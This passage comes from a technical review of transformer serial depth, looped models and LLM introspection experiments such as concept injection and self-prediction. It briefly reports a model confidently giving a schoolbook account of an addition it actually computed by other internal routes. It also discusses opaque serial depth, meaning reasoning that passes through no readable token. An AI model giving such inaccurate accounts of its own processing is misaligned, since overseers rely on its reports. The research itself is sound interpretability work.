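The hidden states of DeepSeek V3 support this reading. Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to find the intermediate values in them. Without filler, the values in the chain of equations appeared one after another through the layers at the answer position. With filler, they appeared in the same order through the layers, but spread across the filler positions. With a written chain of thought, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. The researchers caution that this comparison covers only one task and relies on averaged visualizations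 of the decoded values.

For sums of two recalled numbers, the first number appeared early in the filler, the second later, and the sum in the upper layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrong, both numbers were usually readable but the sum was missing. As in many failures on two-hop questions, the model retrieved what it needed but failed to use it.

To test whether the filler positions mattered, the researchers took pairs of questions that add the same number to different recalled facts, and copied the stored attention data at those positions from one question's run into the other's. With 100 dots, the answer to the question the data came from rose from about 96th to 11th place in the model's ranking, though the model gave that answer in only 13 percent of cases. The filler positions therefore carried information that affected the answer.

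Filler doesn't help every model. According to Brauer and colleagues, Lanham and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing a chain of thought with dots had no benefit in the commercial models of the time. In Brauer and colleagues' own tests, filler helped Qwen 3 480B slightly on the letter task but not on addition.

They also let a newer model, Kimi K2.5, write the filler itself. On the chain of equations, its accuracy rose from 28.7 to 39.2 percent when it wrote 25 dots. Because the model writes the dots, it runs an extra pass for each one, and the output of one pass becomes the input of the next. But if it writes a dot regardless of what it has computed, the dot carries no result back to the lower layers, so the extra passes add no useful serial depth.

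### Letting lower layers read higher ones

Back attention feeds hidden states back into the model without turning them into words. Yu and colleagues designed it to fix failures on questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", where the result of the first hop reaches the last position too late.

The model first runs a normal forward pass and keeps its hidden states. A chosen low layer then searches the states from higher layers, at the same or earlier positions, and adds a weighted mixture of them to its own input. If s contains the low-layer states and t the higher-layer ones, the addition is

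B = softmax(s Wq (t Wk)ᵀ / √d′) t Wv Wo

where the W matrices are new trained weights and d′ is the size of the vectors being compared. The formula is the same as for ordinary attention, except that t comes from higher layers than s. The model then runs the pass again from the low layer with this addition.

When small transformers were trained from scratch to add two or three numbers, a one-layer model reached 83.8 percent accuracy. Back attention raised this to 93.8 percent, slightly above the 92.5 percent of a two-layer model. With back attention, the single layer could run a second time using its own output, which gave the model an extra step.

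Yu and colleagues then inserted back attention at layer 6 of four pretrained models and trained only the new weights. Accuracy on two-hop questions from Biran and colleagues' dataset rose as follows.

| Model | Before (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 11.5 | 47.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 8.8 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6.5 | 37.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 8.8 | 40.1 |

These gains are more convincing than the repair rates for back-patching, which counted a question as repaired if a search found any pair of layers that happened to work for it. Here, the trained weights had to select useful states without access to the answer. In the Mozart example, the last position at layer 6 mostly read the states at "mother" from layers 27 to 30, where a late first hop would be.

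But the baseline is the original models, which had no extra training on the task. Some of the improvement may come from learning the format of the questions, or learning to stop giving the bridge entity as the answer. A fairer control would train the same number of new weights at layer 6 but let them read states only from that layer. If back attention still did much better, access to higher layers would be the likely reason.

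### Running the layers several times

If a looped transformer, also called a recurrent-depth model, has a block of L layers that runs R times, it applies

D = L × R

layers in sequence. Every stored fact in the block becomes available again on each loop, so the assumption behind the simple count of lookups is much closer to the truth.

Ouro, a family of open models from Zhu and colleagues, applies this idea at a larger scale than the symbolic networks. The models have 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters and run their layers four times. The smaller one has 24 layers, so it applies 96 in sequence. The researchers trained both models on 7.7 trillion tokens and report that the models match standard ones two to three times their size on most benchmarks.

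Looping seems to help models combine facts rather than store more of them. In separate tests with small models, looped and standard versions with the same number of parameters both stored about two bits per parameter. But on invented three-hop questions, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher, models with more loops needed fewer training examples and learned faster than the standard six-layer model.

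A comparison on nested arithmetic separates the effect of sharing layers from the effect of adding them. The models had to evaluate expressions with up to 24 operations without writing down any steps. A standard 12-layer model got 34.8 percent right. A three-layer model run four times also applied 12 layers in sequence, but it got 92.2 percent right with far fewer parameters. A six-layer model run twice got only 35.1 percent, so the benefit of sharing depended on the arrangement. The researchers suggest that a looped model learns a repeated procedure more easily because it has to learn it only once, while a standard model must learn it separately in different layers.

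*Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (2025) finds that accuracy rises with the logarithm of depth, for looped and standard models alike:

accuracy = α log D + β

The looped models ran four layers between one and 12 times. Under this formula, going from 24 to 48 layers adds no more accuracy than going from 4 to 8. On a group of simple reasoning tasks, adding depth through loops had 1.19 times the effect of adding it through new layers.

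Running more loops at test time can also increase the number of hops a network handles. Kohli and colleagues trained one small network with eight loops on up to 16 hops, and it handled 24 hops when they ran it for more loops. A network trained with six loops went from 13 hops to 17. Networks trained with four or fewer loops did not improve.

The researchers then trained several networks on the same questions, which had at most 12 hops. The network with six loops could answer 14-hop questions, and the one with eight could answer 19-hop questions. So the difference came from the number of training loops, not just from the harder questions used to train the deeper networks.

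Running too many loops hurts performance, which the researchers call overthinking. The correct answer's lead in score over its strongest competitor grew over the first loops, peaked and then shrank. Varying the number of loops during training slowed the decline, but running beyond 15 loops still brought no further improvement on longer chains.

The larger Ouro models didn't extrapolate in the same way. The 1.4-billion-parameter model scored 41.2 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with one loop and 67.5 percent with four, the number used in training. With eight loops, its score fell to 64.5 percent, so more depth at test time doesn't always help a pretrained model. These scores don't measure how many hops Ouro can follow, because MMLU mixes recall with reasoning.

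A loop also doesn't guarantee that the next run can use what the last one produced. *DiscoLoop* (2026) reports that in ordinary looped transformers, the bridge entity can often be decoded from the hidden state after the first loop, but that state differs from the entity's input vector as a token. When the researchers decoded the entity and inserted its input vector before the next loop, they nearly closed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar combinations of facts without further training.

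This is good evidence for the format explanation, because the ordinary loop already provided the extra layers and access to the stored facts. It also suggests that part of the benefit of writing "John Lennon" comes from the form in which the name is fed back into the model. The model proposed in *DiscoLoop* feeds back both the decoded entity's input vector and the hidden state, so it gets the readable form of a written token without writing one. The researchers tested it on symbolic and invented-language questions and did some training on ordinary text. They leave open whether further training could add the same kind of loop to a large model that began without one.

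## Whether a report on one's own state is a second hop

A model that answers a question about itself may face the same difficulty as one that has to name the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". The first step of a self-report produces an internal state, and the second step takes that state as input and describes it. If the comparison holds, a self-report could fail because the state forms too late for the second step to use, as a two-hop answer may fail because the model resolves "John Lennon" too late.

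The idea goes back to *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models to predict their own behaviour. One prompt lists Laos, Peru and Fiji and asks for the next country, and a model might answer "Togo". In a separate conversation, the researchers ask the model what the second character of its response to that prompt would be. The model has to say "o" without first writing "Togo".

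Binder and colleagues suggest that a model might do this by self-simulation. It would compute its answer internally, as it normally would, and then extract the property from that answer. In their sketch, the model computes the behaviour at some layer n and the property k layers higher. Balesni and colleagues describe this as a form of two-hop reasoning with only one memory lookup.

| | Two-hop question | Self-prediction |
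|---|---|---|
| Input | "Imagine" | Laos, Peru, Fiji |
| Intermediate result | John Lennon | Togo |
| Second step | find his spouse | find the second letter |
| Output | Yoko Ono | o |

Whether only one lookup is needed also depends on the question. A model reads tokens rather than letters, so it must have learned how "Togo" is spelled, and finding the second letter may be a lookup too.

Binder and colleagues suggested self-simulation as a possible mechanism but did not test it. A commenter on their LessWrong post, *LLMs can learn about themselves by introspection*, objected that a model's answer and its prediction of that answer may simply arise from similar processes. One of the researchers agreed that this was quite possible and added that the models need not be doing anything "very self-aware and sophisticated".

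### The layer budget

Suppose a state forms at layer s, and the model needs r further layers to turn it into words. In a network with L layers, the model can report the state within a single pass only if

s + r ≤ L

If a 32-layer model forms the state at layer s = 20 and needs r = 8 more layers to report it, the report is ready at layer 28. The state could form as late as layer 24 and still leave enough layers for the report.

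Some questions also require a judgement about the state. For example, Binder and colleagues asked models whether they would have chosen the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model has to settle on an option, classify it, and then say yes or no. If the judgement takes j layers, the condition becomes

s + j + r ≤ L

| State forms at layer | Layers for judgement | Layers for wording | Report ready at layer | Fits in 32 layers? |
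|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 8 | 28 | yes |
| 20 | 4 | 8 | 32 | just |
| 20 | 6 | 8 | 34 | no |
| 14 | 6 | 8 | 28 | yes |

These numbers are illustrative, and real networks may not separate the steps so clearly. A model could start preparing its words while the state is still forming.

Self-simulation may leave the fewest layers for the second hop. When a model answers the country question directly, it only has to produce "Togo" by the last layer, and ordinary training puts little pressure on it to finish sooner. If it normally reaches the answer at layer 28 of 32, it has four layers left to find the second letter. It could then answer every such question correctly and still be unable to describe its answers in advance.

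*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) makes the stronger claim that a single pass through a fixed number of layers can't produce true introspection. It defines true introspection as self-simulation that a system can nest to any depth, modelling itself, then its own self-modelling, and so on. Each level needs more computation, so a fixed number of layers can't support unlimited nesting. But this conclusion follows largely from the definition. A model needs only one level to report one state, so the argument doesn't show that a fixed-depth transformer can never report on itself.

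### Why going back to an earlier state doesn't reset the depth

A model can look back at the states of earlier tokens, but later positions can read a layer-20 state only from layer 21 upward. That leaves 12 of the 32 layers for the report, however far away the later position is.

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, define opaque serial depth as the length of the longest computation that passes through no interpretable step, such as a written token. For Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, they calculate an upper bound of

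11,322 + 20 × log2 T

basic operations, where T is the number of tokens. Lengthening the text from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens raises this bound from 11,522 to 11,662, or about 1 percent. A longer text gives the model many more states to report on, but hardly any more steps in which to do it.

The budget also seems to be growing slowly. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover et al., 2026) finds that a similar measure mostly follows the number of layers in open models and has risen slowly in recent years. It also cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the computational depth of the company's frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

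Writing "Togo" would make it available to the next pass from the first layer, just as writing "John Lennon" does. But if a model begins a report with "I notice that", those words contain no information about the state, so the next pass must still read it from layer 21 upward.

### Three things a model can report on

The budget applies differently depending on whether a model reports on its current computation, its computation at earlier tokens, or its behaviour in a hypothetical situation.

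Suppose a model must report its confidence in an answer before giving the answer. If its confidence settles only when the answer does, near the top of the network, few layers remain to produce the report. This is the clearest case in which a state could exist but form too late to be reported.

If the state formed at an earlier token, the model can process the question about it in the lower layers of later positions. In that case, r is only the number of layers the model needs after the question and the state are combined, and the starting point is still the layer where the state formed.

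In a hypothetical situation, the model first has to create the state. This takes many layers if the answer has several words, because each word normally depends on the words before it. With s = 20 and r = 8, a model that silently computed three words in sequence and then reported on the third would need 3 × 20 + 8 = 68 layers. It would need fewer if it planned the whole phrase at once. Binder and colleagues write that long responses "likely cannot be simulated in the forward pass".

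A model may also predict its behaviour without simulating it. If it has learned that it usually chooses the cautious option, it can recall this as a single fact. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes policy introspection, which concerns a model's behaviour, from mechanistic introspection, which also concerns its parameters or activations. In one of the paper's tests, a model must immediately predict what it would choose in an ethical dilemma if it first reasoned in writing. It can't run all of that written reasoning in one pass, so a correct prediction must come from a method that takes less computation.

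### Where self-report differs from a two-hop question

A model needs a stored fact about John Lennon to find Yoko Ono, and the layers that hold that fact may already have run by the time it identifies Lennon. It may not need any further fact to report its own state. The mismatch of form that Balesni and colleagues propose could even help with such a report, because a vector suited to producing the word "Lennon" may be a poor input for finding his spouse but is what a model needs to report that it is representing Lennon.

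Some reports may need very few layers. In concept injection, researchers add a vector for a concept, such as the sea, to a model's hidden states and ask the model whether it notices anything. Jack Lindsey notes in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) that a single MLP layer could in principle detect a departure from one fixed baseline. The real mechanism must be somewhat more complex, because the baseline depends on the prompt.

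Researchers disagree about whether such a detector amounts to introspection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) set two conditions. The report must depend on internal information that the input doesn't reveal, and the model must form a representation about its own representation. A rule that outputs "my activations were altered" whenever a vector exceeds a certain length could meet only the first condition. Singh and colleagues say the same of self-simulation, because a model can compute what it would do without representing anything about that computation. If the second condition requires a separate step, meeting both would use more of the budget than the length rule or self-simulation.

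Training is another difference. Internet text contains many sentences that reward a model for combining facts about people, but almost none that describe the model's hidden states. Lindsey notes that models never encountered concept injection in training, so any ability to detect it must have developed for another purpose. Internet text does contain people's descriptions of their own minds. Comșa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, asked Google's Gemini to write a poem about elephants and describe its creative process. The model claimed to have read the poem aloud several times. A model can produce this kind of report by imitation, no matter how many layers remain.

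A model can also learn about its state from its own writing. Comșa and Shanahan asked Gemini whether its sampling temperature, a setting that controls how randomly it chooses tokens, was high or low. In one example, it correctly answered that it was low, giving as its reason that its responses had been consistent and focused. The temperature had affected the text, which then entered the model at layer 1, so the depth limit did not apply.

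Comșa and Shanahan count this as introspection because the state caused the accurate report. It would not qualify under Singh and colleagues' conditions, because anyone reading the same text could draw the same conclusion. Experiments on depth may therefore measure reading comprehension unless they keep clues about the state out of the text.

### Predictions that could separate the explanations

If a model fails to report a state, it may have too few layers left, it may never have learned to make such reports, or the state may not reach the position where the report forms. The predictions in this table are inferred from the layer budget and assume that only one of these problems is present.

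| Test | Too few layers | Missing training | Missing access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vary the layer where the state forms | accuracy drops beyond layer L − r | low at every layer | low wherever the route is missing |
| Add a judgement of j layers | the drop moves j layers lower | no such shift | no such shift |
| Copy the state to a lower layer at the same position | helps | little effect | little effect |
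| Copy the state to the reporting position at the same layer | little effect | little effect | helps |

If self-report is limited by too few remaining layers, states that arise in later layers should be harder to report, but a drop in accuracy alone is weak evidence of this limit. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) disturbed one of nine sentences inside a 64-layer model and asked it to identify which one. The model was right 89.6 percent of the time when the disturbance was at layer 0, but only 37.7 percent at layer 6. About 57 layers remained after layer 6, so a simple shortage of layers is an unlikely cause. It would be more informative to know where the drop occurs and whether it moves when the question requires another step.

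Copying a state to a lower layer is back-patching applied to self-report, and it needs the same controls as on two-hop questions. Asking the model whether anything unusual has happened adds a complication, because the patch itself is unusual. The model might correctly say yes without having gained any access to the original state. Asking about the state's content would avoid this problem.

Training on self-reports would be a less decisive test. If a short period of training taught a model to report new states, the natural explanation would be that it had failed before because it lacked training. But it could also have failed because it had too few layers, since training could make the states form earlier or reduce the number of layers needed to word the report.

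If depth limits self-report, looped models should gain the most. When a 32-layer model runs four times, a state that forms at layer 20 of the first loop has 108 layers left, compared with 12 if it forms at the same layer of the last loop, so states from early loops should be easier to report.

Chen, Liu and Shao (2026), in *Loop as a Bridge*, proposed that looping might help a model monitor its own representations, but the Ouro models they tested identified injected concepts mainly when the injection came in the final loop. Extra layers may not help if training never taught the model to preserve such a state through the next loop. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, could predict from an Ouro model's hidden states whether its answer would be correct, but found no evidence that the model itself used this information. A test of self-report therefore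 has to score what the model writes, not just what a probe finds in its hidden states.

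## What experiments on self-report show about depth

If a self-report fails because too few layers remain, it should fail when the state forms in a late layer and succeed when the same state is available in an earlier one. Most experiments on self-report tested whether a model's reports are accurate and whether they depend on its internal states, so the evidence on depth is mostly indirect. Models often fail these tests, but in several cases researchers greatly reduced the failures without adding layers.

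### Predicting one's own answers

Binder and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about its own behaviour, then asked it to predict what it would do on datasets it had not seen. They also fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first model and asked it to predict what the first model would do. In each pair they tested, the first model predicted its own behaviour better than the second did. They concluded that models have privileged access to some facts about themselves, meaning access that an observer with the same behavioural data lacks.

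The advantage did not extend to longer or more complex behaviour. A depth limit could explain this if a model predicts its answer by working it out silently. But long answers also vary more from one attempt to the next, which makes them harder to predict by any method. To isolate depth, researchers would have to compare behaviours that are equally variable but take different numbers of steps to work out.

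The models may not have worked out their answers silently. Lindsey cites Song and colleagues' argument that models predict other models better the more similar they are, and that every model is most similar to itself. Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in predicting themselves beyond what this similarity would produce. If they are right, a model may predict its answer without computing it first, and there would be no intermediate state that could form too late.

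Song and colleagues also studied a simpler kind of self-knowledge, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes. They compared models' statements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, with the probabilities that models assign to sentences. A model's statements matched its own probabilities no better than other models' probabilities. This could be because models get almost no training in reporting their own probabilities. Depth could also explain it, since a token's probability exists only after the last layer, when no layer is left to use it, although the states just below the top contain much the same information.

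Naphade and colleagues tested how well models predict their own behavior without special training for it. In one task, a model had to give the k-th word of its answer to a prompt, for k from 1 to 10, without writing out the answer. Across this and three other tasks, models predicted themselves better than other models predicted them (p = 0.021).

The scores on the k-th word combine all ten positions. A breakdown by position would be better evidence about depth, since a model that silently generates one word after another should do much worse once it has to generate more words than it can in a single pass.

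In the test with ethical dilemmas, GPT 5.2's immediate predictions matched the choices it made after written reasoning more closely than its immediate choices did. Asking for a prediction may just have prompted a more considered answer. A single forward pass has no room for the written reasoning, so accurate self-prediction doesn't show how much depth the predicted behaviour would need.

Naphade and colleagues also showed how a model could predict its own answers by recall. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on 500 questions to produce randomly chosen labels as the first or second word of its answers. The model then became better at predicting that word, although they had never trained it on questions about itself. It may have learned to associate each question with its label, which it could use both to answer and to predict its answer, so the prediction would take one hop instead of two.

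### How success varies with the layer of injection

Concept injection lets researchers choose where a state enters the network, so it is better for testing depth. Lindsey made a vector for each of 50 words by recording a Claude model's hidden state after the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracting the average state for other words. He told the model that he might inject a thought, then added the vector at one layer while the model read and answered the question.

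A response counted as a success if it was coherent, reported an injected thought before mentioning the concept, and named the right concept. At the best injection layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials. The production versions of Claude never falsely claimed to detect a thought in 100 trials without an injection.

Opus 4.1 did best when the injection came about two thirds of the way through its layers. A shortage of remaining layers could explain why later injections succeeded less often, but not why earlier ones did too, since they left more layers. Lindsey recorded and injected the vector at the same layer, so success depended on both how well that layer represents the concept and how much processing followed.

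One kind of failure at later layers resembles a depth limit. When a vector for "amphitheaters" was injected at a late layer, the model first denied detecting anything, then wrote the word in the middle of a sentence, noticed that it was odd and changed its answer. Once written, the word entered the next forward pass at layer 1, so every layer could process it. The same behaviour could arise without a depth limit if the injected vector pushed the word directly into the output and the model then noticed that it didn't fit the sentence.

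*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) repeated the experiment with 821 concepts in two large open models. Neither model claimed to detect an injection in trials without one (30 for Qwen and 50 for Llama). The table gives detection rates among coherent responses, averaged over injection strengths.

| Model (layers) | Highest detection | Lowest detection | Layers left after the lowest |
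|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B (94) | 53.9%, layer 30 | 3.6%, layer 80 | 14 |
| Llama 3.1 405B (126) | 31.7%, layer 30 | 4.3%, layer 70 | 56 |

A shortage of layers could explain Qwen's result, but probably not Llama's. Llama had 56 layers remaining at the point where detection was lowest, more than Llama 3 8B has in total, and a yes-or-no report seems unlikely to need so many. Detection in Llama was also no lower at layers 80 and 90, where even fewer layers remained.

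These rates also include some false agreement. At many layers, an injection made Qwen just as likely to say that another model had received an injected thought as to say that it had received one itself. Even at layer 30, where its reports about itself were more distinctive, a strong injection made it claim in 29 percent of trials that it felt as though it had hands. An injection can therefore make a "yes" more likely without the model detecting anything. The size of this effect varies by layer, so a curve of detection rates by layer combines it with any real detection.

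Lindsey found a different best layer for another kind of report. He inserted an unrelated word, such as "bread", into the model's previous reply and asked whether the word was intentional. Opus 4.1 usually apologised for an accident. When he also injected the concept of bread before that reply, the model was more likely to claim the word was intentional. Injecting the concept after the reply had no similar effect, so the model apparently checked the word against an earlier state.

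This worked best at a layer slightly over halfway up and did not work at the layer two thirds of the way up. If comparing the word with an earlier intention takes extra layers, the layer budget would predict a lower cutoff. But the two tasks differ in more than their number of steps, and Lindsey interprets the difference in depth as a sign of separate mechanisms.

### A detection circuit with a fixed place in the network

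In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B detects an injection. The model has 62 layers, and they usually injected at layer 37. Features called gates promote the answer "No" by default, and most of them are in layers 45 to 61. Other features, called evidence carriers, become more active as an injection gets stronger and suppress the gates. Evidence carriers are most common at layer 38, immediately after the injection.

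In trials with an injection, the researchers reset the most important gates to the activity they have without one, and detection fell from 39.5 to 10.1 percent. When they copied the gates' activity from injection trials into trials without an injection, the model falsely reported one in up to 25.1 percent of them. The gates therefore have a causal role in detection, though they don't account for all of it.

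To study naming separately, the researchers started the model's response with a statement that it had detected a thought, so the model only had to name the concept. Resetting the gates reduced correct naming from 57.7 to 46.2 percent, a much smaller drop than for detection. Naming also improved as they moved the injection toward the last layers, while detection was best with injections in the middle layers. Detection and naming thus depend on largely separate mechanisms at different depths.

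This contrast is some of the best evidence that depth can matter for self-report. To name a concept, a model may only need to turn the injected vector into a word, and a vector near the output is well placed for that. Detecting an injection takes further processing, because the model has to judge whether the state fits the context. If the budget applies to self-report, adding this judgement should make late states harder to report.

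The circuit also suggests that detection depends more on which layers perform it than on how many layers remain after the injection. The MLP at layer 45 had the largest effect on detection whether the researchers injected the concept at layer 29 or at layer 37. If detection took a fixed number of layers, the most important MLP should have been eight layers later for the second injection. The concept apparently has to arrive before layer 45, so one injected at layer 50 would miss this MLP even with 12 layers left. This resembles the late-resolution hypothesis for two-hop questions.

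For injections that come early enough, most failures seem to have another cause. When the researchers removed a direction in the hidden states associated with refusing requests, Gemma's detection rate rose from 10.8 to 63.8 percent. False claims rose from 0 to 7.3 percent, so the gap between the two rates still grew by about 46 percentage points.

They got a larger gain by adding one trained vector to the MLP output at layer 29. On concepts not used to train the vector, detection rose by 74.7 percentage points with no false claims. The vector was the same on every trial, so it carried no information about whether a concept was present, and it added no layers. The researchers think it mainly made the model more likely to report what existing mechanisms had already detected.

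Post-training had a similarly large effect. Gemma's base version, trained only with pretraining, reported an injection in about 40 percent of trials whether or not there was one. In OLMo 3.1 32B, a model whose developers publish each stage of training, detection became reliable only after preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse responses. Within each model, all these versions have the same number of layers.

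### Reports that form and then disappear

In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) traced a model's self-report through its layers. They injected concepts into Qwen2.5-Coder-32B at layers 21 to 42 of 64, but only while it processed the first part of a conversation. They then stopped the injection and asked the model whether it had detected a thought. Any correct answer had to come from the stored states of earlier tokens.

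The injection raised the probability of "yes" in the model's output only from 0.2 to 0.3 percent. But when the researchers applied the logit lens, "yes" began to stand out around layer 48, and its probability approached 100 percent at layers 58 to 62. It then fell sharply in the last two or three layers.

These layer numbers allow a rough estimate of how much depth the report needs. A readable "yes" took about six more layers if the model used the state from layer 42, or about 27 if it used the state from layer 21. Even on the higher estimate, a state could form at layer 37 and the report would still be ready by layer 64. The report could need fewer layers than these estimates, because the logit lens may miss an answer in its early form.

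Here the model seems to have formed the report in time and then suppressed it. Lederman and Mahowald saw a similar pattern in Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. On trials where the models denied an injection, the injection had often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000 in the middle layers, but this increase shrank in the late layers. Injections had the opposite effect on unrelated questions whose answer was clearly "no", so the pattern doesn't come from a general push toward "yes".

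The prompt can also determine whether the report reaches the output. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues lengthened the prompt, without changing the model's depth, by adding a document explaining how a transformer might access its earlier states. The probability of "yes" then rose to 39.9 percent with an injection but only to 0.8 percent without one.

When asked a vaguer question, whether some concept seemed particularly salient, the model was 68 percent accurate without any document and 84 percent accurate with meaningless filler text. However, it might have answered by noticing which topic came most readily, without detecting an intervention. The effects also differ between models. In Llama 3.3 70B, the document about introspection lowered accuracy from 75.2 to 37.9 percent.

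### Detecting a disturbance without knowing what it is

A model can detect an injection and still name the wrong concept. When Qwen3-235B did this in Lederman and Mahowald's tests, 74.8 percent of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess, at 21.3 percent. The researchers argue that detection is content-agnostic, meaning the model registers a disturbance without access to its content and then makes up a plausible concept.

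On this view, the second step of the report never receives the concept, so extra layers would not help the model name it. The researchers found similar evidence when they put the injected word into the model's earlier reply. With an injection at layer 35, adding the word raised correct naming in Qwen from 6.1 to 23.8 percent. At every layer in both models, it improved naming more than detection.

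Correct names also came later in Qwen's responses than wrong ones. Wrong guesses appeared after about 12 words, while correct names appeared after about 15 words when the injection was at layer 20 and about 43 when it was at layer 35. Taken alone, this suggests a depth limit that the model overcomes by writing, since each written word starts a new pass.

In another test, the researchers stopped the injection at the end of the prompt instead of continuing it through the response. Detection stayed about the same, but for injections at layer 50 or above, Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often. The number of layers above the injection was the same in both versions, so it doesn't explain the drop. The continued injection probably kept pushing the model toward the concept until it wrote the word.

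Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found more information about content. They gave their model a shuffled, numbered list of nine concepts and asked it for the number of the injected concept, again after the injection had stopped. At layer 62, under the most favourable prompt, the logit lens gave the right number for "programming" in 99.9 percent of cases and for "death" in 89 percent, but never for "cats" or "bread". Overall, the answers carried 1.66 bits of information about the concept, out of a maximum of log2 9 ≈ 3.17.

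So the content can reach the position where the model answers, at least for some concepts, but that doesn't show that the model uses it to detect an injection. The researchers accept this objection and note that the content was easiest to read under prompts where detection was no better than chance.

Singh and colleagues question whether models detect injections specifically or anything unusual. In Lindsey's design, the model's state is unusual exactly when someone has injected a concept, so a model that detects injections and a model that detects anything unusual would give the same answers. Singh and colleagues added a condition in which the prompt tells the model that it is obsessed with a concept, but nobody changes its hidden states. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's result, often called this an injection too. When the researchers offered "manipulation of the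 prompt" as a third possible answer, Llama performed near chance and Qwen mostly claimed that nothing had happened.

This weakens the claim that models monitor their own states, but it doesn't invalidate the comparisons between injection layers. Injection trials and normal trials use the same text, so whatever the model detects, the difference must enter at the injected layer and reach the output through the layers above it.

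The objection is more damaging for tests in which a model learns to report a label derived from its own hidden states. In one such test, the label depends on whether the model relies more on its own knowledge (the capital of France is Paris) or on a false claim in the prompt (it is Rome). Llama 3 70B predicted one version of this label correctly 46 percent of the time. Singh and colleagues trained a probe that received only the input vectors for "France" and "Rome", before any layer had run, and it was right 50 percent of the time. Gemma 3 27B scored 48 percent, and its probe scored 57 percent. If the input vectors are enough to predict a label, the model can start working it out in layer 1, so success does not show whether the model can report a state that forms late.

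### Information that reaches the answer but not the report

In the experiment where Rubin and colleagues disturbed one of nine sentences, they also checked whether the information was available inside the model by training a linear probe on the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, after layer 24 of 64. The table compares the probe with the model's own answers for a strong disturbance at layer 0 of OLMo 3 32B.

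| Stage of training | Probe, % right | Model's answer, % right |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3 | 11.1 |
| Released base model | 99.1 | 89.6 |

Early in training, the model answered at chance even though the location of the disturbance was already readable at the answer position with about 40 layers left. A shortage of layers or a failure to move the information there can't easily explain this. With more training, the same architecture learned to answer correctly.

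At such an early stage, however, a model struggles with many kinds of question, so the failure may have little to do with self-report. The comparison also favours the probe, which learned from 288 labelled trials while the model saw no solved examples. A probe can also find information in a form that the model doesn't use. Even in the untrained network, with random weights, the probe identified the sentence in 37.2 percent of cases.

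A model can also confidently misdescribe a computation it has just done correctly. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the sum of 36 and 59, and it answered 95. They traced its features and found that one route estimated the size of the sum while a parallel route worked out its last digit, and the model combined the two. When they asked how it had reached the answer, it described the method taught in schools of adding the ones, carrying the 1, then adding the tens.

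Depth could contribute to this failure if the relevant states form in layers too late for later positions to interpret them. A simpler explanation is that the model learned to add and to explain addition from different kinds of training. Text written by people contains many explanations of carrying the 1 and almost no descriptions of the routes Claude uses internally to add. The model could give the carry-the-1 explanation without using its earlier states, however many layers remained.

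Researchers could test this by changing the features that estimate the size of the sum and asking the model for its explanation again. If the computation changed but the explanation did not, the explanation would fail Lindsey's grounding criterion, which requires a report to change when the state it describes changes.

### The missing direct test

None of these researchers describe, in their main experiments, copying a late state to a lower layer and checking whether the model's report improves. They varied the layer where they injected an artificial vector, which also changes how well the vector fits the states around it. The closest test of added depth used looped Ouro models, and its results went against the simple prediction that states from early loops are easier to report.

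The circuit in Gemma would allow a more direct test. Researchers could inject a concept at layer 50, above the MLP that matters most for detection, and save the resulting state. They could then insert this state at layer 40 of a second run and compare the result with that of inserting an equally large but unrelated state. They should also score whether the model names the right concept, since the insertion alone could trigger detection.

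Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' method could show whether self-report is limited by the number of layers it needs or by where those layers are. They injected at 22 layers together, but the same experiment would work with one layer at a time. If "yes" always became readable a fixed number of layers after the injection, that number would be the depth the report needs. If it always became readable around layer 48, the report would instead depend on particular layers, and a state that formed after them would come too late to be reported.
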